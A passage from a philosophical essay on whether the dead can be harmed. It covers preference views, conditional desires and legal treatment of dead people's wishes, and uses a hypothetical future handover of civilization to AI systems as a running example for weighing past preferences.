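Pitcher and Feinberg still have to explain how a fire in 2021 could matter to a breeder in 1990. They say that the fire makes something true about 1990 without causing anything then. Heathwood illustrates this with Mia, who lights a cigarette and announces that it is her last. Five years later she smokes another. The second cigarette has no effect on the first, but it makes it true that the first was not her last. Likewise, because of the fire, the breeder spent 1990 wanting something that was never going to happen. If having a frustrated preference is bad for a person, this was bad for her in 1990, although nobody could know it until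 2021.

James Stacey Taylor, who defends Epicurus in a 2012 book, accepts that events after a person's death can change which descriptions are true of that person. But he thinks being worse off is a different kind of property, because something has to cause it. *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics*, Olick's review of the book, reports that Taylor also holds a hedonistic account of welfare.

Heathwood replies that the argument needs only two steps. First, the fire makes it true that the breeder's preference in 1990 was a frustrated one, which nobody disputes. Second, having a frustrated preference is bad for a person, so things were worse for her in 1990. Taylor can reject the second step, but only by rejecting the preference view in general, not just its application to the dead. Philosophy Now's sceptical article *Are There Duties To The Dead* also rejects the view in general. It concedes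 that Pitcher can make his case if harm is whatever goes against a person's important desires or interests, but calls that definition "false and useless".

Boonin's *Dead Wrong* (2019), the fullest recent defence of harm after death, offers another reply to the charge of backward causation. Timmerman (2022) describes it in *David Boonin*, a review of the book. In Boonin's example, Carol cheats on Bob, who never finds out. If this harms him, it harms him the instant she does it, however far away he is. But no physical cause can act instantly across a large distance. So if we accept that Carol harms Bob, we must also accept that frustrating someone's preference doesn't work like physical causation. Timmerman thinks the comparison is sound, but it seems to him more like an argument against desire theories than for harm after death.

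Joan Callahan objected that on Pitcher's view, an arsonist who burned the seed would be to blame in 1990, long before he did anything wrong. This objection seems easier to answer, because we can date the harm to 1990 and still say that he became blameworthy in 2021, when he lit the match.

The more serious problem is that the view makes the breeder worse off during her life because of what happens after it. If a colleague has exactly the same career and experiences until they both die in 2020, but his seed survives, the view implies that she is already worse off than he is in 1990, even though they are equally healthy, hopeful and admired. David Velleman rejects this because he thinks that how well a person is doing now is a fact about the present and not about her relation to the future. The view also implies, just as oddly, that in 1981, when the colleague has barely begun, he is already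 benefiting from the survival of wheat he hasn't bred yet. Steven Luper, who defends Pitcher's approach, admits that people don't usually think they have got what they want until it happens.

### Other dates for the loss

Philosophers who find this too strange have proposed other times for the breeder's loss.

| Where the view places the loss | When the fire was bad for her | Did she exist then? |
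|---|---|---|
| While she had the preference | 1980–2020 | Yes |
| At the event | 2021 | No |
| At the preference and the event together | 1980–2020 and 2021 | Only for the first part |
| At no time | Never, though it was bad for her | The question doesn't arise |

Harriet Baber holds that the loss occurs at the time of the event, as most people would first assume. She has to accept that something can be bad for a person at a time when that person does not exist. Her view also has trouble with preferences about the past. Heathwood imagines a new baseball fan, Fabienne, who learns that the Dodgers played in the 2018 World Series and comes to want them to have won, but they lost. Baber's view implies that their defeat was bad for Fabienne in 2018, before she cared about baseball.

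Others try to identify someone who still exists in 2021 for the fire to harm. Daniel Sperling proposes a non-material "Human Subject" that always exists, and Christopher Frugé once suggested that people continue after death as abstract objects. Heathwood doubts that such things could fare badly, since they aren't conscious. Even if one did, it isn't clear why that would be bad for the breeder.

Duncan Purves places the loss at the time of the preference and the time of the event, taken together. This reflects that frustration requires both a preference and a world that fails to match it. But the breeder is dead for part of the time when she is supposed to be suffering the loss.

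The last option is that the fire was bad for her but not at any time. This can't be true of everything bad, since a headache is bad for you while you have it. Heathwood considers limiting the claim to harms after death and calls that "dubiously ad hoc". The Encyclopedia's entry describes a better version, which its defenders apply to death itself. They compare a person's whole life with the life she would otherwise have had. If her actual life is worse, that is timelessly true, just as 6 is timelessly less than 7.

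The accounting formula compares outcomes in this way. It takes into account whether an outcome frustrates a preference, not when, so an individualist can use it without dating the loss. But the question of timing remains. Death makes a life worse by taking away later pleasures, which would have had dates. The fire is supposed to make the breeder's life worse by adding something bad to it, and a critic can fairly ask when in her life that bad thing occurs. Pitcher and Feinberg's answer is the only one in the table that places it entirely within her life, so an individualist probably has to accept that answer, including what it implies about the colleague.

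### Wronging the dead without harming them

Ernest Partridge argued in 1981 that "after death no events can alter a moment of a person's life". He thought the fire could harm the breeder by frustrating a preference only if it happened while she still had that preference. But he also held that we can wrong the dead. If her assistant had promised to guard the seed and then sold it, he would have wronged her even if her life went no worse.

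Some philosophers infer from such wrongs that the dead can be harmed, because we usually wrong people by harming them. The argument is weak, because the broken promise explains what the assistant did wrong without appeal to harm. The same premise may also lead someone who is certain that the dead can't be harmed to conclude that we can't wrong them either, which is Taylor's view.

Taylor still wants to explain why the fire seems so bad. He says it is a harm *for* the breeder, because it thwarts something she cared about, but not a harm *to* her, because it doesn't change her welfare. Olick suspects that there is no real difference between the two. But Taylor's distinction resembles Sobel's distinction between making a person's life go worse and disregarding something that deserves weight. It would also let an individualist say that the breeder's wish mattered without having to say when any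 loss occurred.

Boonin wants more than this. He begins with the painter Clyfford Still, who spent most of his life trying to ensure that one museum would house all his work. About thirty years after his death, he got his wish. Boonin thinks this was good for Still, and that it would have harmed him if someone had scattered his roughly 2,400 works around the world. His argument has three premises:

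- It is possible to harm a person without her ever feeling it, as Carol harms Bob.
- If so, frustrating a person's preferences harms her.
- If so, it is possible to harm her after she is dead, since people have preferences about what happens then.

An objective list theorist can resist the second premise by saying that Carol harms Bob because he lacks an honest relationship. Chan (2023), in *David Boonin, Dead Wrong*, replies that this wouldn't save the sceptic, because an item on the list could also depend on what happens after death. Chan is right, but the individualist needs the loss to come from a preference. If the list includes being dishonoured but not a handover, the dead can lose something, but the nurse still loses nothing by the handover.

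Boonin also narrows the second premise to deal with cases like Parfit's stranger on the train, so that frustrating a preference harms a person only if what she wanted is "relevant to" her life. Still's paintings and the breeder's wheat clearly meet this condition, but the nurse's wish for humanity to go on running its own affairs may not. So even if Boonin has answered Epicurus, he hasn't shown that the nurse can be harmed after her death. Timmerman thinks Boonin's argument will mainly persuade people who already find desire theories attractive, and not philosophers who reasonably start from other theories.

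### Preferences that people give up

Even if the dead can be harmed, it doesn't follow that every past preference counts. Brandt imagines that his six-year-old son decides to celebrate turning fifty by riding a roller coaster. Nobody planning for the boy's lifetime welfare would pay attention to this. Parfit similarly describes a man who, when young, wanted above all to be a poet but now has no interest in poetry. He seems to have no reason to write poems for the sake of his younger self.

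This is awkward for the individualist, because by 2021 the breeder doesn't want anything either. If we count a preference only when the person still has it when the event happens, we can ignore the boy's wish, but we also have to ignore the breeder's.

Perhaps the boy wanted to ride only if he would still want to at fifty, in which case his preference no longer applies. The breeder's wish had no such condition. But even if the boy had insisted that he wanted the ride even if he would hate the idea by then, Heathwood finds it implausible that missing it would be at all bad for the man.

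A more promising suggestion is that the son changed his mind and the breeder never did. Heathwood answers that we could ignore the son's boyhood wish even if he had lost it through a blow to the head. But many people who think the fire was bad for the original breeder would say the same about a breeder who had dementia in her last year and forgot the wheat entirely. So losing a preference by accident doesn't always cancel it. The son's wish was about how he would spend his fiftieth birthday, and at fifty he can decide that for himself, with or without a head injury, whereas the breeder with dementia has no new view about what should happen to the wheat.

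Suppose a woman campaigned for thirty years to keep people in charge of civilization, was persuaded at sixty that AI systems would run it better, and died believing that. If every frustrated preference is bad for a person during the time she holds it, a handover to AI after her death makes those thirty years worse for her. It seems much more natural to go by her final view. The individualist can adopt a rule that a considered change of mind cancels an earlier preference, while illness and death don't. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the claim that frustrated preferences are bad for people, so the individualist has to defend it separately.

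The individualist could instead say that the boy's frustrated wish was a real harm that we may ignore because it lies in the past. A well-known example of Parfit's supports this. A patient wakes up in hospital without knowing whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one painful hour today. He won't remember the pain either way. Most people would hope for the ten hours yesterday, though that is far more pain. If we may disregard past harms, we can disregard the boy's wish. But on Pitcher's view, the breeder's loss is also in the past by 2021, so the arsonist could disregard it too, and the individualist would have to accept that the dead can suffer losses but that these losses don't matter.

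This may go too far. The patient is choosing for himself, and it is less clear that other people should care so little about his past pain, or that the bias is also rational for frustrated preferences. Chan reports that Boonin thinks we should be neutral between our own past, present and future preferences, which makes the boy's wish harder to dismiss. In *What We Owe Past Selves*, Munch similarly argues that if we should respect the privacy of the dead, we sometimes ought to respect that of our own past selves.

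Preference utilitarians, who think we should satisfy preferences as far as possible, have to decide which past preferences matter. Bykvist (2003) addresses this problem in *The Moral Relevance of Past Preferences*. In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Rønnow-Rasmussen outlines three general positions they could reasonably take and argues that each creates new problems.

### Whether the wishes of the dead fade

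If the breeder was worse off while she had the preference, it doesn't matter how long after her death the fire comes. A fire in 2521 would frustrate a preference she had in 1990, just as one in 2021 would. So the preference view gives no reason to count a dead person's wishes for less as centuries pass.

Some of the fading we expect occurs because a wish has already been largely satisfied, not because it is old. If the seed survives until 2521, it will have fed people for five hundred years, and the breeder will have had most of what she wanted, so the fire matters less. The same may be true of the nurse's wish if she wanted humanity to have a long future but not an endless one. If she wanted humanity to last forever, the Sun will frustrate her wish whatever anyone does. The accounting formula treats every preference as either satisfied or frustrated, so it would then give the same loss whether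 humanity ends in 2400 or a million years later. To avoid this, we would have to let preferences be satisfied by degrees.

Old preferences also tend to rest on beliefs that turned out to be false. A farmer who died in 1400 may have wanted his descendants to keep their king because he thought God had appointed the king. If we count only what the farmer wanted for its own sake, this wish may count for little. We would be discounting it because it rests on a false belief rather than because it is old, and we would do the same for someone who died last week.

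The remaining preferences of the dead could still carry a great deal of weight. We counted only people who exist in both outcomes, to keep the formula from favouring extinction. That includes the dead, who by common estimates outnumber the living by more than ten to one. Chan raises this worry about Boonin's view, and gives the example of the Paris authorities who emptied overflowing cemeteries into the Catacombs in the late eighteenth century. The dead would presumably have objected, and the living needed the land. Boonin suggests weighing such wishes by their strength, but Chan finds this suggestion too brief to settle the larger cases. The formula also has no term for how long someone holds a preference. For forty years, the breeder wanted her wheat to feed people, and *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight* asks how much this duration should affect a preference's weight.

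If the preferences of the dead count, the individualist has a reason to object to humanity's ending even though the people of 2300 don't mind it, because the nurse and many others minded while they were alive. But he also has to count the dead who disagreed with her. The *Didache*, an early Christian manual, includes a prayer for this world to pass away. Anyone who sincerely prayed for that gets some of what they wanted in 2400, unless we set their wish aside because of the beliefs behind it.

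### Kaczmarek and Beard on the sacrifices of the past

Kaczmarek and Beard claim that extinction would wrong past people, whatever those people preferred, by making their sacrifices for posterity less worthwhile. They think this would be true even if humanity unanimously chose to end itself. On their account, if someone makes a great sacrifice that duty doesn't require, and reasonably expects it to let another person achieve a greater good, anyone who then fails to promote that good wrongs her.

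In the main example, Michael gives part of his liver to a stranger, Jeff, and so shortens his own life by ten years. Jeff drinks heavily after the operation and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Most people would say Jeff has wronged Michael by wasting the gift.

Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, objects that it is unclear what it means to realize the benefits of a sacrifice. If a sacrifice becomes worthwhile at some point, past sacrifices may already have reached it. She also denies that we betray anyone's trust by squandering such benefits, because trust requires an agreement and we never made one with our ancestors. She thinks your neighbours wouldn't betray you if you gave them a million dollars, hoping they would start a college fund for their children, and they remodelled their kitchen instead.

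Kaczmarek and Beard reply in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?* that worthwhileness comes in degrees, so a sacrifice can always become more worthwhile. They think the neighbours do betray your trust but may be justified, since giving up the kitchen would be a sacrifice of their own. This trust is an expectation that people will respond to moral reasons, so it needs no agreement. Their account differs from the preference view because the trust also doesn't depend on the giver's "wishes, dreams and hopes".

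Finneron-Burns also objects that Kaczmarek and Beard assume people benefit from being brought into existence. Someone who thinks extinction wrongs nobody is unlikely to grant this. They answer that a good life can be good for a person without being better for her than never existing. Many people alive today are grateful to those who prevented a nuclear war, although they would never have been born if there had been one. The complaint against extinction still belongs to the people who made the sacrifices, not to possible people who miss out on life.

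This seems a fair answer to the charge of begging the question. But their account doesn't avoid Epicurus's objection. Michael may well be alive when Jeff drinks himself to death, but our forebears are not alive to be wronged. As Heathwood notes, anyone who thinks a person must exist to be harmed may also think she must exist to be wronged.

The account also has limits. Kaczmarek and Beard accept that nobody has to make a greater sacrifice than the original one, and that obligations to the past should be decisive only if they broadly fit our own interests and our idea of a good life. Raising children fits neither the interests of the people of 2300 nor their idea of a good life, so they could be allowed to stop even if this wronged their ancestors to some extent. The handover might make the sacrifice of a soldier who died for self-government less worthwhile, but it need not diminish that of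 a doctor who died testing a vaccine, if people remain healthy under AI direction.

The nurse made no such sacrifice, so this account gives her no complaint. An individualist who wants to include her has to appeal to her preference instead and accept what follows from Pitcher's view. If the handover takes place fifty years after her death, she was already worse off when she was forty, even on days when she was perfectly happy. The people who decide on the handover will be deciding, in part, how well her life went. If the handover is going to happen, many people alive today are worse off now than they would otherwise be, and none of them can tell. The individualist could avoid these consequences by saying, as Partridge might, that overriding the nurse's wish would wrong her without making her life go worse, but then he could no longer say that the handover is a loss for her.

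## Preferences that depend on being alive and preferences that do not

Even if the dead can lose something, many of the wishes people express about the future were never meant to apply after their deaths. A man who says he wants good train services in thirty years may only be thinking of the trains he expects to ride. If he dies next year and the railway later closes, it would be odd to count the closure as a loss to him. An individualist who adds up preferences about humanity's future must distinguish wishes like his from the nurse's.

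### Williams on reasons to go on living

Bernard Williams distinguished preferences that depend on being alive from preferences that do not in "The Makropulos Case" (1973), an essay on whether it would be good to live forever. The title refers to a play by Karel Čapek whose heroine, Elina Makropulos, takes an elixir that keeps her at age 42 for three hundred years. By then nothing interests her, and she refuses another dose and dies.

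Williams imagines a man who expects great suffering and is deciding whether to kill himself. Many of the man's preferences don't help him decide. He wants to eat whenever he is hungry, but if he dies he won't be hungry. Gorman (2016) gives the example of wanting to keep wearing youthful clothes if one lives into one's nineties, which is no reason to live that long. Williams calls desires like these conditional, because they depend on being alive. But suppose the man decides to live because he wants to finish a novel. That desire can't depend on his being alive, because it is his reason to stay alive. Williams calls it a categorical desire. He thinks death is bad for us partly because it frustrates such desires, and that Elina Makropulos had none left.

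Some categorical desires can be satisfied only while the person who has them is alive. The novelist wants to finish the book himself, so he can't get what he wants if he dies first. A mother's wish for her children to do well may also give her a reason to stay alive, but it can still be fulfilled or frustrated after she dies. The same is true of the nurse's wish for humanity. It doesn't depend on her being alive, although it may give her little reason to stay alive if she can't do anything to help.

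### Cancelled preferences

In "Desires" (2008), Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley argue that a preference is neither satisfied nor frustrated when its condition fails. They are objecting to the usual view, on which every preference is one or the other. Shaw (2019), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, sets out their objection using the case of Tom, who wants to eat but then loses his appetite. The usual view implies that his earlier desire is satisfied if he eats anyway to avoid offending his host, and frustrated if he goes to bed without eating. McDaniel and Bradley think both verdicts are wrong.

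On one account, every preference has an object, which is what the person wants, and a condition under which she wants it. If the condition fails, the preference is cancelled, so it is neither satisfied nor frustrated. The blog post *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008) reports a comparison that proponents of this account make with conditional bets. If you bet on a horse on the condition that it runs, and it doesn't, the bet is off and you neither win nor lose. Unconditional preferences fit the same account because their condition is trivially true.

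We can add this to the accounting formula:

L(O) = Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ × cᵢⱼ(O) × fᵢⱼ(O)

The new term, cᵢⱼ(O), is 1 if the condition of person i's preference j holds in outcome O, and 0 if it doesn't. A cancelled preference therefore adds nothing to the loss, however strong it was.

Shaw doesn't think we need this account of desire, because "satisfied" can mean either that what Tom wanted came true or that eating ended his hunger in the normal way. When Tom eats to please his host, his desire is satisfied in the first sense but not the second, so there is no contradiction. Shaw may be right, but anyone adding up losses still has to leave out the supper that Tom no longer wanted. The formula therefore needs the new term, or an equivalent, on either theory.

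A preference can easily seem conditional when it is not. *Desires with Presuppositions* discusses someone who wants tea if there is sugar. She probably wants tea with sugar, in which case running out of sugar frustrates her preference. McDaniel and Bradley had suggested that wanting Bob to be happy is conditional on his happiness not having terrible consequences, such as a billion deaths. The post argues that we would still want Bob to be happy, but would want even more to avoid the deaths. Bradley agreed in a comment that this explanation seemed better.

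We could make the same mistake about the handover. Suppose a woman wants people to stay in charge but would accept AI direction if it ended childhood cancer. If she would still regret that people were no longer in charge, her preference is outweighed, and we should count its frustration as a loss against the gain. If she would not regret it, her preference was conditional, and there is no loss to count.

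### Being alive, still caring and being there to enjoy it

A preference can depend on a person being alive without depending on them finding out whether it is satisfied. A husband may want his wife to be faithful while he is alive, even if he would never discover an affair, but also be glad for her to remarry after his death.

Other preferences depend on the person still having them. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines wanting to swim when the moon rises. He may want this only if he still feels like swimming then. Parfit thinks many preferences for things we expect to enjoy are conditional in this way, because satisfying them would give us nothing once we had lost interest.

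A third condition is being there to enjoy the result. Someone may want Saturday to be sunny because she plans to sit in the garden. If she has to spend the day in a windowless office, she doesn't care whether it rains.

None of these conditions applies to Parfit's hope that the stranger on the train will do well. He knows the hope will fade, but he wants the stranger to do well even after it does. He thinks the clearest examples of such desires are wishes about what happens after one's death. A person who expects no afterlife knows she won't still have the wish then, so she can't be making it conditional on still having it.

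Someone whose preference does not depend on her being alive could still make it conditional on her holding it until she dies. For example, a campaigner who wants people to stay in charge of civilization might be persuaded at sixty that AI systems would run it better. If she had always meant "unless I come to think otherwise", her change of mind cancels her earlier wish, and the individualist needs no special rule to ignore that wish. He needs one only if she had wanted people to stay in charge even if someone later changed her mind.

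Asker (2024), in *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires*, defends such a rule with the case of Alex, who wants his family to read Maya Angelou's poem "Still I Rise" at his funeral. After careful thought, he comes to prefer "On Aging", and he dies with that preference. Neither preference was conditional on his keeping it. It seems clear that his family should read "On Aging". But if both preferences count equally, reading it harms Alex as much as it benefits him, so his welfare gives them no reason to choose it over "Still I Rise". Asker compares the earlier preference to a promise to exhibit a friend's paintings no matter what, which no longer binds you if she later tells you that she doesn't care any more.

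Asker's principle is that frustrating a preference harms a person unless she abandons it before the time it concerns, and losing it through death or a stroke doesn't count as abandoning it. Parfit thinks we have no reason to satisfy preferences we no longer care about, which may seem to commit him to ignoring the preferences of the dead. Luper concludes in *Past Desires and the Dead* that the argument for this commitment relies on an equivocation.

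Douglas Portmore objects to rules like Asker's. If Alex kept switching between the two poems, the one that counted would depend on which day he died. Portmore also finds it implausible that a person could spend many years working for something, drop it in a sudden infatuation with something else, and lose nothing if it then failed. Asker replies that the principle gives only one sufficient condition for harm, so it doesn't rule out others, and that we could limit it to stable, long-standing preferences. That is enough to show that some harm after death exists, which is Asker's purpose, but an individualist who wants to use the formula has to decide for every preference whether it counts. Somebody who changes her mind about AI every few months may have no preference stable enough to include.

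### Three questions to ask about a wish

We can find out which conditions a wish depends on by asking the person who has it:

1. Would you still want it if you would be dead by then?
2. Would you still want it if you had stopped caring about it?
3. Would you still want it if you would never learn the outcome?

She should answer from her present point of view. Parfit does this when he imagines spending fifty years trying to save Venice. He asks himself whether he wants the city to be saved even if he later loses interest in it, and answers that he does. Scheffler's doomsday scenario already includes the first question, because the asteroid strikes after one's death.

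The third question is useful even if the dead never learn anything, because someone who expects to look down from heaven could answer yes to the first question and no to the third. Other people know that they will be dead but still picture themselves watching. To answer the third question, they have to leave themselves out of what they imagine.

An amateur astronomer wants to see the first city on Mars, a grandfather wants his grandchildren to be safe, and the nurse wants humanity to keep choosing its own course.

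| | If dead? | If no longer caring? | If never learning? | When the handover happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomer | No | No | No | His death has already cancelled the wish |
| Grandfather | Yes | Yes | Yes | The wish is satisfied if his grandchildren are safe |
| Nurse | Yes | Yes, unless she was persuaded | Yes | The handover frustrates the wish |

The astronomer wants the experience of seeing a city on Mars, and he has no interest in one built after he dies. If he would be bitterly disappointed to die before anyone built it, his death frustrates his preference. If he wants to see it only on the condition that he lives that long, his death cancels the preference. In either case, the handover makes no difference to him, because he is dead by then whether or not it happens. He might also want there to be a city on Mars even if he never sees it, but that would be a separate preference,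 and he would answer the questions about it differently.

The grandfather wants his grandchildren to be safe even in a future where dementia has made him forget them or a quarrel has turned him against them. He also wants this for their sake. If he wanted it for his own peace of mind, as Barrett's distinction allows, a convincing lie would satisfy him just as well. His preference therefore still applies after his death, but the handover doesn't necessarily frustrate it. By stipulation, his living grandchildren have good lives to the end, and if he also cares about their descendants, those descendants may be perfectly safe under AI direction.

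The nurse's answer to the second question depends on why she would stop caring. She wants people to run their own affairs even if she later stops caring because of illness or because she has become absorbed in her garden. But if someone persuaded her with a good argument that AI systems would do it better, she would want her later opinion to count instead. Nobody ever persuades her, so her original preference still counts when the handover happens, and the handover frustrates it.

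### Correcting the sum

Researchers who asked these three people just what they hope for would record three wishes about the future. The handover frustrates only one of those wishes, so counting all three as potential losses would overstate what people stand to lose.

The same problem arises when everyone answers the same question. Suppose 60 people out of 100 say they want people to direct civilization, 30 want AI systems to do it, and 10 don't mind. If all the preferences are equally strong, a handover to AI systems seems to produce a net loss of 60 − 30 = 30. But suppose 25 of the 60 only meant that they wouldn't like to live under AI direction themselves, and 5 of the 30 only wanted AI systems to make their own old age easier. The handover happens after they have all died, so we should leave these people out. The net loss is then 35 − 25 = 10.

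Leaving out conditional preferences can also increase the net loss. If all 30 supporters of AI direction had been thinking of their own old age, the net loss would be 35, slightly more than the uncorrected figure. The correction always reduces the total on each side, but its effect on the difference depends on which side has more conditional preferences.

A survey could estimate these numbers by randomly dividing respondents into two groups. Both groups would read that people in the future will be equally well off whether human beings or AI systems direct civilization, so that concern about control isn't mixed up with concern about how well future people will live. The first group would then answer: "Which would you prefer, or would you not mind?" The second group would answer: "Imagine that this happens after you have lived a full life and died, and that you will never find out which it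 was. Which would you prefer now, or would you not mind?" If 60% of the first group and 35% of the second chose human beings, that would suggest that about 25% of respondents gave answers that depended on their being around.

Researchers could follow up by asking respondents whether they want the same outcome even if they later stop caring about it, with separate questions for stopping because of illness, loss of interest or a persuasive argument. The answers would show which preferences depend on the person continuing to hold them, but not how many people will later change their minds.

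It is also unclear whether the longer question reveals a condition that was already there. *Theorizing about Desire* (2008) reports Liz Harman's suggestion that a child who wants to be a fireman when he grows up has an unconditional desire that he hasn't thought through. The post instead calls the desire conditional, because that explains why he loses nothing if he grows up wanting to do something else. Similarly, a respondent who stops minding about AI direction when she reads that she will be dead may never have considered that point before. It still seems right to use her answer to the longer question, because it would be strange to tell her that she will lose something by a handover she has thought about and doesn't mind.

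## How law and custom treat the wishes of the dead

Heathwood suspects that most people would deny that anything can harm the dead. Yet courts carry out dead people's wishes every day, often at the expense of living relatives. An individualist could take this as evidence that the dead have interests we must respect, even if most people would say otherwise.

The living may also enforce wills for their own security, because people work, save and give more readily if they can decide where their property will go. Or they may do it to comfort survivors, who would hate to see their mother's last wishes ignored. All three explanations fit an ordinary will that leaves everything to a loving family, so unusual cases are more useful for telling them apart.

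### Controlling property

In the United States, a will can be unfair and still be valid. Smolensky explains in *Rights of the Dead* that people can usually leave their children nothing, or favor one child arbitrarily, and that only a surviving spouse has a protected claim. People can also attach conditions to an inheritance. In 1967, a Pennsylvania court upheld a will under which three unmarried sons would inherit only if they married women of Greek descent and Orthodox faith. It refused to enforce a similar condition that would have encouraged a divorce.

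In a 1974 Ohio case, Daniel Shapira could inherit only if he married a Jewish woman. He argued that enforcing the condition would violate his constitutional right to marry. The court replied that it was restricting his inheritance, not his marriage. So a grandmother's hope that her grandchildren will marry within the family's religion has no legal force by itself, but if she has money to leave, she can make their inheritance depend on it.

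Other legal systems give the dead less freedom. Under forced heirship, children receive a fixed part of the estate regardless of the will. In France this is half for an only child, two thirds for two children and three quarters for three or more. Classical Islamic law also fixes the heirs' shares and generally lets people leave only a third of their property as they choose.

English and American judges also limited how long the dead could control property. Under the traditional rule against perpetuities, a gift is void unless it is certain from the start that the recipient's right will be settled within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the gift takes effect. A woman can leave a farm to her son for life and then to his first child to reach 21, because any child of his will reach 21 or die within 21 years of his death, ignoring the months of pregnancy. If she instead leaves it to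 her first descendant to become a doctor, the gift is void, because that might not happen for centuries.

South Dakota abolished the rule in 1983, and many states have since repealed it or greatly extended the period. Florida now allows private trusts to last 1,000 years. None of the three explanations accounts for this very well. A federal tax exemption made long-lasting family trusts attractive to the rich, and states competed for the business. Max Schanzenbach and Robert Sitkoff estimated in 2005 that about $100 billion had moved to states that had abolished the rule. The legal scholar Ray Madoff, a leading critic of the trend, argues that wealthy people's growing control over their fortunes after death leaves the living considerably worse off, according to the abstract of *Interview with Ray D. Madoff on Immortality and the law*.

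The law has always allowed charitable trusts to last forever, provided they benefit the public. In the Islamic waqf, a founder similarly dedicates property, such as a row of shops, so that nobody can sell or inherit it. An administrator spends the income as the founder stipulated, perhaps on a hospital or on the founder's descendants. Jurists compared the founder's terms to a sacred text, though some allowed a judge to exchange a ruined building for a productive one. In 1952, Egypt abolished waqfs that benefited families.

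A charitable trust that lasts forever will eventually meet circumstances its founder didn't foresee. If its purpose becomes impossible or impracticable, American and English courts can redirect the money to a similar one under a doctrine called cy-près, from the Norman French for "as near as possible". Francis Jackson, for example, left money to turn public opinion against slavery, but the United States abolished slavery while his will was before the courts. In 1867, a Massachusetts court redirected the money to educating freed slaves.

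### The Buck Trust

Beryl Buck, a childless widow, died in 1975 and left most of her estate for the needy and for other charitable purposes in Marin County, just north of San Francisco. Its main asset was roughly $10 million of stock in a small oil company. Shell bought the company in 1979, and by the mid-1980s the trust was worth about $400 million. Marin was one of the richest counties in the country.

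The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the income, asked a court in 1984 for permission to spend some of it in four neighboring counties with much more poverty. It argued that Buck could not have foreseen such a fortune and would not have confined it to Marin if she had. Marin officials and the state attorney general opposed the request.

In 1986, the judge ruled against the foundation. Marin still had needs that the money could meet, so Buck's purpose was neither impossible nor impracticable. Cy-près did not allow a change just because the money might do more good elsewhere. If it did, hardly any charitable gift would be safe, since somebody can nearly always think of a better use for the money. The foundation gave up its role, and a new foundation in Marin took over. Under the settlement, part of the income went to projects based in the county that might benefit people everywhere,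 including an institute for research on aging.

The comfort explanation fits this case poorly, because Buck left no children to console. The security explanation fits better, since a different ruling might have made other donors nervous. The interest explanation also fits, but it is unclear which ruling would have served Buck's interest. If she wanted the money to stay in Marin however large it grew, the judge gave her what she wanted. But she may have wanted this only if the sum was modest, in which case her preference no longer applied once the oil money came in, and the foundation may have understood her better than the judge did.

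Courts sometimes let foundations depart from their founders' instructions. Albert Barnes, who died in 1951, required his art foundation to leave his paintings where he had hung them, in a gallery outside Philadelphia. When the foundation ran short of money, a judge in 2004 allowed it to move them into the city. The new building reproduces his arrangement room by room. The judge gave up the location to save the collection, which assumes that Barnes cared more about the collection, although he had insisted on both.

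### Bodies, children and manuscripts

People have less control over their bodies after death than over their property. A corpse is not ordinary property, and American relatives have what Smolensky calls quasi-property rights in it, although courts usually respect clear burial instructions. In most American states, a registered donor's consent to organ donation is legally sufficient and the family can't revoke it. Since 2020, English law has presumed that most adults consent unless they opted out. But nurses consult the relatives, and doctors generally won't proceed if the family strongly objects. This family veto is hard to reconcile with the interest explanation, since the donor may have cared more about saving a life than about anything in her will.

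Judges are stricter about reproduction. In *Hecht*, a California case of the 1990s, a man left his frozen sperm to his partner so that she could have his child. The court let her use it, but not sell it or give it away, because he had intended it only for her. A Massachusetts court said in 2002 that silence or ambiguity does not count as consent to becoming a parent after death.

By contrast, some states disregard a pregnant woman's written refusal of life support. Minnesota tells doctors to presume she would have wanted treatment if the fetus could survive to birth. Smolensky attributes such laws to legislators' assumption that the woman did not foresee being pregnant, but mentions sexism as another explanation. Smolensky also thinks legislators find it easier to restrict the autonomy of the dead than that of the living when they dislike the result.

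Courts do not always honor a dead person's wish to have property destroyed. A woman in St. Louis ordered her executor to demolish her house, but in 1975 a Missouri court refused to allow it because demolition would harm her neighbors and heirs and benefit nobody. The judges noted that living owners rarely wreck their own houses because they want to enjoy them, and that once an owner has died, only the courts can prevent the destruction.

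Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his unpublished manuscripts unread. After Kafka died in 1924, Brod published *The Trial* and *The Castle* instead. He said he had told Kafka that he would refuse, so Kafka could have chosen someone else. Terry Pratchett's former assistant, by contrast, followed Pratchett's wishes and in 2017, two years after his death, had a steamroller crush the hard drive that held his unfinished novels. Most readers are glad that Brod disobeyed because they think the books were worth it, but Kafka may still have lost something.

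### Digital replicas

Legislators have recently had to decide who controls computer-generated performances by the dead. California already restricted the use of dead celebrities' likenesses in advertising and merchandise. The California Legislature's *AB-1836 Use of likeness* (2024) strengthened this law to deal with digital replicas. According to Mondaq's *Washington State Enacts Broad Deepfake Personality Rights Law*, the bill extended protection to films and sound recordings, with exceptions for uses such as news, satire and documentaries. The article also describes a broader Washington law, effective June 10, 2026, that covers deceptive replicas of anyone, living or dead, famous or not, including in non-commercial uses.

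New York's 2020 law let producers use a replica of a dead performer if they added a suitable disclaimer. Mondaq's *Fashion's Machine Age?* reports that a law signed in December 2025 requires the heirs' prior consent. The proposed NO FAKES Act would protect the living and the dead nationwide. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously sent it to the full Senate in June 2026, according to Mondaq's *Senate Committee Advances Bill To Protect Name, Image, Likeness And Voice*.

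Cyprus has enacted a law that protects people from deepfakes until 50 years after their death (Wolters Kluwer, *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*). The law closely follows a Danish bill, which IP Helpdesk (2026) expected to take effect on July 1, 2026.

New York's rule protects a dead actor's wishes only if his heirs share them. ElderLawAnswers' *AI and the Digital Afterlife* (2026) describes a film that recreates Val Kilmer with his estate's consent. His family say he would have wanted to take part, and he had approved an AI version of his voice for an earlier film. But if another actor left no instructions, his heirs could agree to a film he would have hated.

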